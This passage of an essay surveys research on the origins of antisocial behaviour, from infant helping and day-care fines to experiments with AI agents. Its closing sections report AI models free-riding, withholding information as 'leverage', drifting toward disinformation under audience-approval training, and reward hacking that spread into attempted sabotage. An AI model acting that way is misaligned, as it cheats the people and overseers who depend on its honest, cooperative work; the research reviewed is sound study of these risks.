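In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. An adult would drop something and try unsuccessfully to reach it, or walk up to a closed cabinet with his hands full. As a control, he sometimes threw the object down on purpose. He offered no reward or praise, yet 22 of the children helped at least once, usually within ten seconds.

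Children are less generous when they have to give something up. In *Egalitarianism in Young Children* (2008), Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach let 229 Swiss children aged three to eight choose either one sweet each for themselves and another child or two for themselves and none for the other. About 9 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with about 45 per cent of the seven- and eight-year-olds.

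These children shared more as they grew up, which suggests that society wasn't teaching them to be selfish. But the trend isn't the same everywhere. Bailey House and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior across Diverse Societies*, tested 326 children from six societies, including foragers and herders. In all six, children's costly sharing declined as they approached middle childhood, then became more like that of the adults around them. Children in very different places seem to start out fairly selfish about sweets and then learn from their own society how much to share.

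Keeping both sweets is selfish, but it isn't antisocial in the sense used here, because the other child's loss of one sweet is no larger than the first child's gain. These experiments are therefore better evidence about where self-interest comes from than about where its destructive forms come from.

### Laws, customs and company

The origin claim looks false if it means that only formal institutions produce the threat of antisocial acts. Its defenders could say that colonial rule had already disturbed the foragers in Fry and Söderberg's sample. But colonial rule can't explain the killings at the Nubian cemetery, which is thousands of years older than the first state. We can't tell from skeletons why someone attacked, but it would be strange if none of the killers had hoped to gain anything.

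Formal institutions might still make violence worse, but the evidence so far doesn't point clearly one way. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* is a cross-cultural comparison that found what its title states, although complex societies differ from simple ones in much more than their laws. Among Pueblo farmers in the American Southwest, violence declined after about 1100 even as the population grew, probably because they formed larger political units and associations that crossed group boundaries.

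The strict claim has not been refuted, but mainly because nobody can test it on people. A fair test would need people who have no norms but who live near one another and compete, since someone with no neighbours has nobody to rob. People who live together soon develop norms, and children learn them before they can talk. An experimenter can build software agents with no social past but cannot find people like that, because a human infant would die without a society.

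## How institutions change what people want

Nobody can raise people outside society to see what they would want, but governments and employers often introduce new rules, and experimenters can do so on a small scale. Researchers can compare people who have lived under a rule with people who haven't, to try to find out whether it changed their motives or only the consequences of acting on them. Hobbes's sovereign needs to change only the consequences, since a man who fears the gallows may covet his neighbour's goods as much as ever. Taylor's argument that the state weakens mutual help depends on a change in motives, because his villagers must become less willing to help.

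### Tastes that people pick up like an accent

Economists have usually taken people's tastes as given. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) calls this "Hobbes' fiction", after a passage where Hobbes asks readers to imagine men who have just sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. Bowles defines a preference as any attribute of a person, other than beliefs and abilities, that helps explain their choices. This includes moral commitments, habits and addictions as well as tastes.

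Bowles identifies five ways economic institutions might change preferences. People choose differently from the same options when the choice looks like a market transaction. Rewards can interfere with the satisfaction people get from acting competently and of their own accord. Rules affect how often people meet the same partner, and so whether a reputation for honesty is worth having. The work people do also shapes their outlook. Bowles cites an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's views on apparently unrelated subjects. Finally, institutions influence how people learn their values, and from whom. Bowles admits that few of these effects have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

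He thinks people acquire most preferences the way they acquire an accent, without choosing them. A population's motives can therefore change even if no adult's motives do. Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby, who studied a Mexican village, concluded that when an economy changes, people who were misfits under the old customs can become the most successful. These former misfits then gain influence over schools and laws, and the next generation grows up with different people to copy.

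In Bowles's model of this process, a habit spreads if it pays well, and also if it is already common, because people tend to copy what most others do. Suppose that everyone has either a cooperative or a selfish habit, and that *p* is the share with the cooperative one. The two habits are in balance when

ασ(*p* − *k*) / (1 − α) = payoff advantage of the selfish habit

Here α is the weight of conformity relative to payoffs, σ is the strength of the pull towards the common habit, and *k* is the share at which conformity favours neither habit. If α and *k* are both one half and σ is 1, the left-hand side is *p* − 1/2.

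Now suppose that selfishness always has an advantage of 0.25. Conformity offsets this advantage when 75 per cent of people are cooperative, so that is the tipping point. If 80 per cent are cooperative, conformity favours cooperation by 0.30, and cooperation spreads. But if a new market replaces regular customers with strangers, honest traders gain less from their reputations, and the advantage of selfishness might rise to 0.35. The tipping point is then 85 per cent, so cooperation begins to decline. If the regular customers return when only 70 per cent of people are still cooperative, cooperation keeps declining rather than recovering, because 70 per cent is below even the original tipping point.

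The numbers are only illustrative. In the case Bowles draws, the payoff gap grows as cooperation becomes more common, and the population settles at a stable mix of the two habits.

### Six tokens and a fine

Suppose someone gives 6 tokens to a common fund out of goodwill. An official introduces a fine for giving too little, expecting it to raise the gift by 3 tokens to 9. But the giver resents the fine, or concludes that giving is now a matter of calculation, and gives 4 fewer tokens out of goodwill. The gift is therefore 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 tokens, less than without the fine. Economists call this *crowding out*, the weakening of a cooperative motive by a reward, penalty or supervision meant to support cooperation.

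A rule can also strengthen goodwill. People who held back because they didn't want to be the only ones giving may give more freely once they know others must contribute, and some may learn from the rule what their neighbours consider right. If goodwill rises by 2, the gift is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 tokens.

| Change in goodwill | Gift with the fine | Gift after the fine ends, if the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
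| **Falls by 4** | 5 | 2 |
| **Falls by 2** | 7 | 4 |
| **No change** | 9 | 6 |
| **Rises by 2** | 11 | 8 |

If goodwill falls by 2, the official sees the gift rise from 6 to 7 and may think the fine is working, though weakly. The damage shows only when the fine ends and the gift drops to 4. A fine that crowds out goodwill can still be worth having. One that added 8 tokens would bring the gift to 10 even if goodwill fell by 4, though the official could then never safely abolish it.

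The last column of the table is the basis of the *removal test*, in which researchers remove a rule and see how people behave without it. Bowles's rationale is that if an institution has changed people's preferences and not just their incentives, the change should also help explain what they do outside that institution. In the example, a gift that returns to 6 suggests that the fine changed only the price of being selfish.

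A gift that stays at 2 is harder to interpret, because information and expectations also outlast a rule. The giver may have learned that the official is lenient, or may expect everyone else to give less. A stricter test puts people in a different situation with different partners, where what they learned under the rule is no longer useful.

In experiments, incentives often undermine people's concern for others. This effect, called crowding out, is far from universal. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experimental studies and found both crowding out and cases in which incentives and concern for others reinforced each other.

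### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known example of a fine that backfired comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals for four weeks in 1998. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter charged for an hour. The centres cancelled it after twelve weeks, and Gneezy and Rustichini kept counting late arrivals for another four weeks.

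| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose for the first few weeks of the fine, levelled off at about twice its original rate, and stayed there after the fine ended.

Many people cite the rise in late pickups after daycare centres introduced a fine as proof that money drives out goodwill. On that account, parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a kind teacher, and then came to see her extra time as a service they could buy. "A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation that doesn't involve goodwill. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were late, so they may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty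 was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't rule out either account. The news that the penalty was mild explains more easily why lateness didn't fall once the fine ended.­

Parents took only two or three weeks to adjust to the fine, so if they had gone back to seeing the teacher's time as a favour after the fine ended, lateness should have fallen at least a little within four weeks. It did not fall, and the goodwill account can explain this only with an extra assumption, which Gneezy and Rustichini phrase as "once a commodity, always a commodity". In this most famous case of crowding out, parents may therefore have come late partly because they had discovered that the managers were lenient.

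Another of their experiments fits the goodwill account better. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and promised some of them another 0.10 shekels for each correct answer. That group did worse than people who were offered nothing extra. Nobody had reason to fear a severe penalty beforehand, so learning that a penalty was mild can't explain the result.

Some researchers have doubted the Haifa study. In a message quoted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown found it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children at each centre never seems to change. A reader replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which may just be the number registered. Brown also reports that the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked to contact the centres, but that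 Gneezy and Rustichini had lost the list of names.

Gneezy and Rustichini later repeated their study in ten day-care centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness again rose when the fine was introduced, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. The report is a preliminary analysis by the same two researchers, so it is weaker support than an independent replication.

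Other evidence points the other way. In an online survey that readers of the 2024 blog post discuss, people who imagined themselves as day-care parents said a fine would make them more punctual, and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. However, people may not know how they would really behave. A French city that fined late parents had a better result than Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think they were just buying extra time.

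### Habits from a repeated game

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand applied the stricter removal test. They gave people practice at cooperating or defecting, then moved them to games with different rules. In the first stage, 96 people in a Harvard laboratory played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. Half the sessions used the first set of rules below and half the second. The last column shows the result of the earlier formula for permanent retaliation, (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

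| | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Chance of another round | Chance needed for cooperation to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative environment** | 5 instead of 4 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| **Uncooperative environment** | 6 instead of 4 | 1/8 | 2/5 |

As the formula predicts, cooperation was common in the first environment and rare in the second. Everyone then played several one-off games, so they had no later rounds to consider. One was the *dictator game*, in which a player divides money with someone who can do nothing in return. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7 per cent of the money, compared with 9.5 per cent for people from the uncooperative one.

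Wealth doesn't explain why people from the cooperative environment were more generous. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums, and these people finished the first stage with slightly less money. Expectations about the recipient's next move can't explain the difference either, since the recipient had none. Givers might still have thought better of recipients who had been through the same friendly first stage, so Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and with recipients who had not taken part in the first stage. The givers still gave 27.4 per cent after the cooperative environment and 16.5 per cent after the other.

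The change seems to have been more a matter of habit than of considered values. Participants also answered three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The first stage had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right.

In a second experiment, with 122 new participants, people from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards someone else. This is close to the willingness to uphold norms that Taylor thinks the state erodes.

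The experiments compare a good environment with a bad one, so we can't tell whether the good one increased generosity or the bad one reduced it. The "institution" was also only the prospect of meeting again, with no authority to punish anyone. *From good institutions to good norms* helps with both problems by comparing people who had played under a central authority that punished free-riders with people who had played without punishment. The first group gave more in a later dictator game, but the authority did not directly make them more willing to punish others themselves.

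If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, people in a village with good constables might become more generous without getting better at keeping order themselves. If the constables left, the villagers would cope well with a flood but might not be able to deal with a thief.

### A rule for one game and none for the other

Most institutions cover only part of what people do. A tax office can check wages more easily than cash payments, and a manager can count the hours people teach but not how often they help a colleague. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) tested whether a rule in one area affects how people behave in another.

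In one experiment, 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich played in groups of four. Each group played two identical games side by side for 20 rounds. In each game, players received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each point contributed earned the group two points but returned only half a point to the contributor, so each game was a social dilemma.

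Some groups played both games without rules. In others, an authority watched one of the games and confiscated all of a player's earnings from it if they contributed less than a minimum. The minimum was either the full 20 points or the lowest amount proposed in a group vote.

Players almost never broke the rule. The imposed minimum raised contributions to the regulated game by 11.12 points on average. It also raised contributions to the unregulated game by 3.38 points, from 9.15 to 12.53. When groups chose their own minimum, contributions rose by 8.12 points in the regulated game and 3.12 in the unregulated one. For each point the minimum added in the regulated game, people voluntarily gave another 0.3 or 0.4 of a point in the unregulated game.

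When the rule ended, people who had lived under it kept contributing more than people who hadn't, even in a single round with strangers. Crowding out would lead us to expect the opposite, and the penalty was much harsher than 10 shekels. People who had lived under the rule expected others to give more and were more willing to match whatever others gave. Engl and colleagues measured the two separately, so they could tell that the rule had changed people's motives as well as their expectations.

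The improvement was limited. By the last round, contributions to the unregulated game had fallen to about 7 points under the imposed rule, compared with 4 in groups that had never had a rule. The imposed rule also converted few free-riders, the people for whom Hobbes's authority was most needed. People contributed something to the unregulated game 76 per cent of the time without a rule and 78 per cent of the time with the imposed one. The improvement came mainly from larger contributions by people who were already giving, the moderates in Hobbes's terms.

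Ostrom's laboratory groups did very well with sanctions they had chosen themselves, but the goodwill a rule creates seems to depend more on how gradually it is tightened than on who chose it. In experiments by Engl and colleagues, the rule's effect on the unregulated game grew from 1.09 points in the first five rounds to 4.63 in the last five when groups voted on the minimum, but showed no clear trend when the experimenters set it at 20 from the start. The groups that voted had also raised their minimum gradually, from an average of 7 to nearly 18. When the experimenters imposed the same gradual increase on other groups without a vote, the effect grew in the same way. When they changed the voting so that groups adopted strong rules early, it didn't grow.

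### A kingdom, some villages and the market

A laboratory session lasts a few hours, but people live under states for generations. Two studies of historical states tried to measure long-term effects and reached opposite conclusions.

The Kuba Kingdom arose in the early seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. It had courts with juries, a police force and taxes, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and small chiefdoms. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), Lowes, Nunn and colleagues compared people whose ancestors came from the kingdom with people whose ancestors lived just outside it. The Kuba descendants were less likely to follow rules and more likely to cheat for money. Kuba parents also thought it less important to teach children to follow rules. This is roughly what Taylor would predict, because parents have less reason to develop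 their children's consciences if courts and police make people behave.

Dell, Lane and Querubin (2018), in *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam*, compared villages on either side of an old boundary. The strong state of Dai Viet had governed one side through the village, its basic administrative unit, while the Khmer Empire had relied on personal ties between patrons and clients on the other. Long after both systems disappeared, people on the Dai Viet side were better at organising public goods and help for the poor, and their villages were more prosperous.

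Both studies are versions of the removal test, but with less control than a laboratory experiment. The Kuba kingdom and its neighbours may have differed in ways unrelated to courts. The Vietnamese results measure what villagers achieved together, which may owe as much to inherited know-how as to goodwill. One plausible explanation for the different results is that the Kuba state enforced rules on people's behalf, while Dai Viet required villages to manage much of their own business. Two cases are too few to establish this, but it fits the finding that central punishment made people more generous without making them more willing to punish.

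Comparisons between present-day societies tend to link good institutions with cooperative people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had students in 16 cities play a game in which they could contribute to a common pot and pay to fine one another. In some cities, players often fined people who had contributed more than they had themselves. This was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. Peer sanctions like those Ostrom admired can therefore do harm where people resent cooperators.

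Such a correlation doesn't show which came first, since cooperative people may build better courts. Peysakhovich and Rand addressed this problem in their experiments by randomly assigning people to environments. They found some evidence that people from the uncooperative environment were also more inclined to punish cooperators.

Evidence about markets is also divided. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, found that people in small-scale societies with more market trade divided money more fairly with strangers. But Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found in an experiment that market competition and anonymity each made people care less about others. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of market people are used to. Bowles distinguishes a brief, impersonal sale from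 lasting dealings between people who know each other. A trader who depends on returning customers gets regular practice at treating strangers fairly, which an hour of bidding against anonymous rivals doesn't provide.

### When rules weaken goodwill and when they build it

In the earlier formula for Taylor's feedback loop, *k* is the number of further tasks that neighbours abandon for each one the government takes over. Engl and colleagues' results correspond loosely to a negative *k*, since each point of enforced cooperation added roughly 0.3 points of voluntary cooperation. With *k* at −0.3, a government that began with ten tasks would end up with fewer than eight. So Taylor's loop is at least not a general law of artificial social orders.

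Much seems to depend on what people see others doing under the rule. In the regulated game, nearly everyone contributed, so each player spent 20 rounds among cooperators and came to expect cooperation elsewhere. In Haifa, parents saw more and more families arriving late for a fine they could easily afford. A weak penalty may be worse than a strong one or none, because people stop treating the act as wrong but the penalty is too small to deter them. The French scheme suggests that an authority can reduce this danger by explaining whom the offence hurts.

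Effective enforcement can also leave people out of practice at handling conflict themselves. Someone who can always call a constable may remain kind to neighbours but never learn to confront a thief or settle a quarrel. The experiments can't rule this out, because nobody in them lived under the authority for longer than an afternoon or brought up a child under it. If the Kuba findings are right, the damage happens mainly through how parents raise their children. A fair test of Taylor's argument would have to follow a village long enough for its children to grow up with constables and then live without them.

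## Where antisocial conduct in artificial agents comes from

Researchers can rerun a software agent's history with one thing changed. They cannot do the same with a village, for example by removing its police. People choose the agent's scoring, environment, instructions and training data, so if it attacks or cheats, the cause must lie in one or more of these choices.

| Possible source | How to test it |
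|---|---|
| **Reward function** | Score the same agents on something else |
| **Scarcity** | Make whatever the agents are after plentiful |
| **Prompt** | Remove or reword the instructions |
| **Training**, on human text or in later contests and exercises | Put differently trained models in the same situation |

The record of where antisocial conduct in large language models comes from is incomplete. Companies publish little about how they train the models, and even a full list of a model's training texts wouldn't show which ones led it to bargain hard.

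### Apples and a beam

The apple-picking programs built by Leibo and colleagues had no prompt and had read no human text. Each began knowing nothing and learned only by trial and error, over 40 million steps, treating the other program as part of its environment. The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a program stayed out of the game after two hits. The programs fired at each other more when apples were scarce and when two hits removed a rival for longer.

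A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose a program can pick at most one apple every two steps and needs ten steps to aim and fire. If the patch grows an apple every step, both programs can pick at full speed, so removing the rival gains nothing. If the patch grows an apple only every five steps, two programs sharing it get one apple each every ten steps, while a program on its own gets two. Removing the rival for 50 steps then gains the attacker 5 apples, against the 1 apple it missed while aiming. Removing the rival for 5 steps gains only half an apple, which is less than the attacker missed.

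When Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful programs with aggressive ones, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. This strongly supports Hobbes, because the programs have no laws, customs or ancestors, and scarcity is enough to set them against each other. They also have nothing like pride, since their scores don't depend on who has more. In Rousseau's terms they have only *amour de soi*, a concern for their own welfare, and they still attack. But Rousseau expected such creatures to be peaceful only while they could find food elsewhere, and the programs do fire at each other less when apples are plentiful.

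Scarcity has this effect only because the designer gave each program a point for every apple it picked and nothing for the other's apples. If both had been scored on their total, removing the rival could never have helped, because two pickers gather at least as many apples as one. A follower of Hobbes will say that the score stands for hunger, since one person's eating doesn't relieve another's hunger. A critic can say that it works like private property, because it credits every apple to a single owner. Hunger seems the closer comparison, as the programs can't store apples or claim a right to them. But the designer also left out pity, which Rousseau thought was as natural as hunger. In the simplified game, a program would stop gaining from a 50-step attack if it lost at least four-fifths of a point for each apple the attack cost its rival.

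Later researchers found the same pattern in other games. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that self-interested programs trained from scratch don't learn to cooperate in social dilemmas unless somebody modifies them. In their game, five players share an orchard that stops growing apples if nobody leaves it to clean a polluted river. They modified the programs to dislike having a worse reputation for cleaning than the rest of the group. This is a kind of *amour-propre*, and it does good here because the programs compare what they contribute rather than what they own. Both human players and the modified programs kept the river clean when they could recognise one another, but failed to when everyone was anonymous.

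### Nine agents told to be selfish

Language-model agents are trained on a great deal of human text before an experiment starts, and experimenters often give them more. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put nine such agents, run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a world with food and land. Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Each day it ate 1 unit of food and could farm, rob, trade or donate once. A robbed agent could fight back or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and was supposed to protect it from others.

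In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single sovereign. In the run that Dai and colleagues chart day by day, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, the agents' behaviour changed as follows:

| Share of all actions | Before the sovereign | Under the sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| **Robbery** | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| **Robbery that the victim resisted** | 31.2% | 1.0% |
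| **Farming** | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| **Offers to trade** | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Scarcity can't explain much of the robbery, even though this looks like Hobbes's story throughout. A day's farming produces an amount of food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. With 10 units of land, an agent produces 5 units of food on average, five times what it eats, so an agent that only farmed would rarely go hungry.

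The prompt is a better explanation. Dai and colleagues told each agent that it was self-centred and that no ethical considerations restrained it. They told it to take pleasure in its social position, which it could raise by robbing but not by farming. They also told it that it would have to rob to survive if it had less than 1 unit of food, although it could have farmed. In effect, they gave the agents *amour-propre* and a world that rewarded it. When they restricted the agents to their most probable responses, the agents only robbed and resisted, which suggests that robbery was the most natural way to follow the instructions.

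The agents also received individual scores for aggressiveness and covetousness, but these made little difference, perhaps partly because they were hard to interpret. The prompt gives the range for covetousness as 1.1 to 1.6, but Dai and colleagues drew the values from a distribution with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5, so only about 4 per cent of agents would get a score in that range.

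The rules strongly favor the rise of a sovereign. Concessions are permanent, and when a superior concedes to another agent, its subordinates go with it. The number of independent agents can therefore fall but never rise, and eight concessions are enough to leave one agent in charge of the rest. Long's Q-learners, by contrast, had to keep voting for their Sovereign. The agents in this model still had to learn when to concede, and those that could remember only one day took far longer to learn, if they learned at all.

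Some of the peace also follows directly from the rules, since subordinates can't resist a superior and robbing them brings no status. It is also unclear whether the agents trusted one another more. They offered more trades under the sovereign but accepted only about 30 per cent of them, down from 33 per cent. A better test of where the robbery comes from would keep the land and food the same and leave out the instructions to be selfish and seek status.

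### Who supplies the stakes?

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, define an agent as having a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat. They object that experimenters usually describe a payoff to language-model agents, and often tell them to maximise it. The agents then behave much as game theory predicts, so the experiments reveal little about what they would have pursued otherwise.

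Experimenters also fix the payoffs in studies of people, but Anagnou and Salge reply that we know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models bring to an experiment. Their objection is strong against using such experiments to find out where antisocial motives come from. It matters less for experiments on whether agents need rules, because those experiments can take the agents' aims as given.

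Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes that last only as long as the prompt from stakes that a model inherits from its training and carries into every task. They call the inherited stakes "emulated" because the model acts as if something mattered to it, although it has no needs. In one experiment they discuss, Zhu and colleagues asked models questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. The models often switched to a wrong answer after reading that several other participants had all chosen it, even though nobody had offered them a reward for agreeing and the other participants existed only as text.

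A simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, which Anagnou and Salge also describe, is closer to Hobbes's subject. The experimenters told agents that they would die if their energy fell below zero, but didn't tell them to avoid dying. Under extreme scarcity, the highest attack rate among agents running on the strongest models was over 80 per cent. Anagnou and Salge suggest that death has bad associations in the text the models learned from, so the models favour actions that avoid it. They regard this evidence as weaker than the evidence for conformity.

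If they are right, scarcity can lead to attacks in two different ways. The apple-picking agents attacked because a designer's score rewarded it. Masumori and Ikegami's agents had no such score, and may have attacked because people have written so much about fearing death. To separate these influences, Anagnou and Salge propose comparing the same model before and after its later training, and with and without an explicit reward.

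### Free-riding that nobody asked for

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, explained the rules of a game to language models without telling them what to aim for. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In a group of seven, a contributor gets back about 0.23 tokens for each one it gives. Each round, the agents could also choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't.

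The study compared conventional language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A free-rider here is an agent that gives 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o1-mini** | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
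| **o1-preview** (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

The reasoning models contributed less, but it isn't clear that reasoning was the cause. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution went up, although free-riding was most common at the highest reasoning setting. Reasoning models also differ from conventional ones in other parts of their training.

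Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed often cited game theory to explain their choices. They may have been giving the textbook answer. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with a correct answer, and in this game a player maximises its own payoff by contributing nothing. Anagnou and Salge point out that a model is likely to recognise a public goods game from its training data. But recognition can't fully explain the behaviour, because the main patterns largely persisted when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the game as a story.

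Agents in that game could at least gain by free-riding. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied a situation in which an agent gains nothing by refusing to help. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks, each requiring four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Sending information was free, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

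To find out whether the models were unwilling or just bad at the job, Yadav and colleagues automated each half of the exchange in turn. The figures are percentages of what the simple program achieved:

| Model | Normal play | Requests automatic, so agents mainly had to share | Sharing automatic, so agents mainly had to ask and submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
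| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-4.1-mini was mostly incompetent. OpenAI's o3 did nearly perfect work when it could count on help, but did very badly when its main job was to give help. In 39 per cent of its private notes it planned explicitly to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote notes like this. Macpherson accused Hobbes of putting the habits of a market society into the state of nature, and o3 brought those habits into a world that had no market.

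Three of the four possible sources explain little of this, because sharing didn't reduce the sender's own earnings, agents could copy information without limit, and they were prompted to cooperate. The remaining source is training, but human text alone can't be responsible, because all the models had learned from a great deal of it and only some haggled. Each company's later training of its models seems a likelier cause.

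The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. In normal play, it answered 95 per cent of requests truthfully, but it did much worse when the requests were automatic. It may have coped badly with the number of messages, so unwillingness may not fully explain its low score. Despite the paper's title, capability was almost uncorrelated with performance across the eight models.

The agents could normally see one another's revenues, and this comparison may have worsened outcomes. When Yadav and colleagues hid the revenues, public messages and the agents' own past notes, GPT-5-mini completed 49 per cent more tasks and o3 completed 22 per cent more, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 per cent fewer. Rousseau would have expected the improvements in the first two models. But the researchers hid all three kinds of information at once, so hiding the revenues may not have caused them.

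### Rivalry among users and for audiences

Selfishness can also spread by imitation, as in Bowles's model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this on simulated users of AI assistants. They asked three models to write strategies for several social dilemmas. In half the prompts they asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and in the other half for a selfish one. The effect of these instructions varied by model. In a public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time and its selfish ones 8 per cent, compared with 39 and 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

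The researchers then gave 512 simulated users one strategy each. After every few games, each user looked at another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. With scores running from 0 to 1, the chance of copying was

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>)

where *d* is the other user's score minus one's own. Users with equal scores copied half the time, and a user who was 0.1 behind copied about 52.5 per cent of the time. The pressure to imitate success was therefore quite gentle, but it continued for 2,000 generations. In the table, 0 per cent is the worst total result the game allows and 100 per cent the best.

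| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Result, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Result, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Avoiding a shared disaster** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Using a shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The payoffs explain part of the difference between small and large groups. In the public goods game, the experimenters doubled each contribution of 1 point and divided it among the group. A contributor got half a point back in a group of 4, but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64, so the net loss from each contribution was almost twice as great in the large group. Willis and colleagues add that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then do well and attract imitators, much like Axelrod's clusters of tit-for-tat players.

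The experimenters gave the agents the option to be selfish, and competition only spread selfishness. The agents were also anonymous and couldn't communicate, so they couldn't build reputations or agree on rules.

Companies can also train a model directly on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model, playing 20 people, chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on the chosen versions. In the version of the training shown here, the models were also trained to predict the audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages for problems.

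| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading sales claims** | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Populist language in election messages** | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Disinformation in election messages** | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts** | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
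| **Disinformation in posts** | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nobody rewarded the models for lying, just as nobody rewarded the apple-pickers for firing, yet misconduct increased even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. Most of the changes are small. The largest percentage increase in the paper, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, amounts to about three more posts in every hundred, while Llama's posts became more accurate. El and Zou also didn't separate the effect of competition from that of learning from an audience's approval. A model that learned from approval without a rival might have exaggerated just as much.

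### The same act with permission

Training can also produce misconduct beyond the act that earned the reward. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misconduct.

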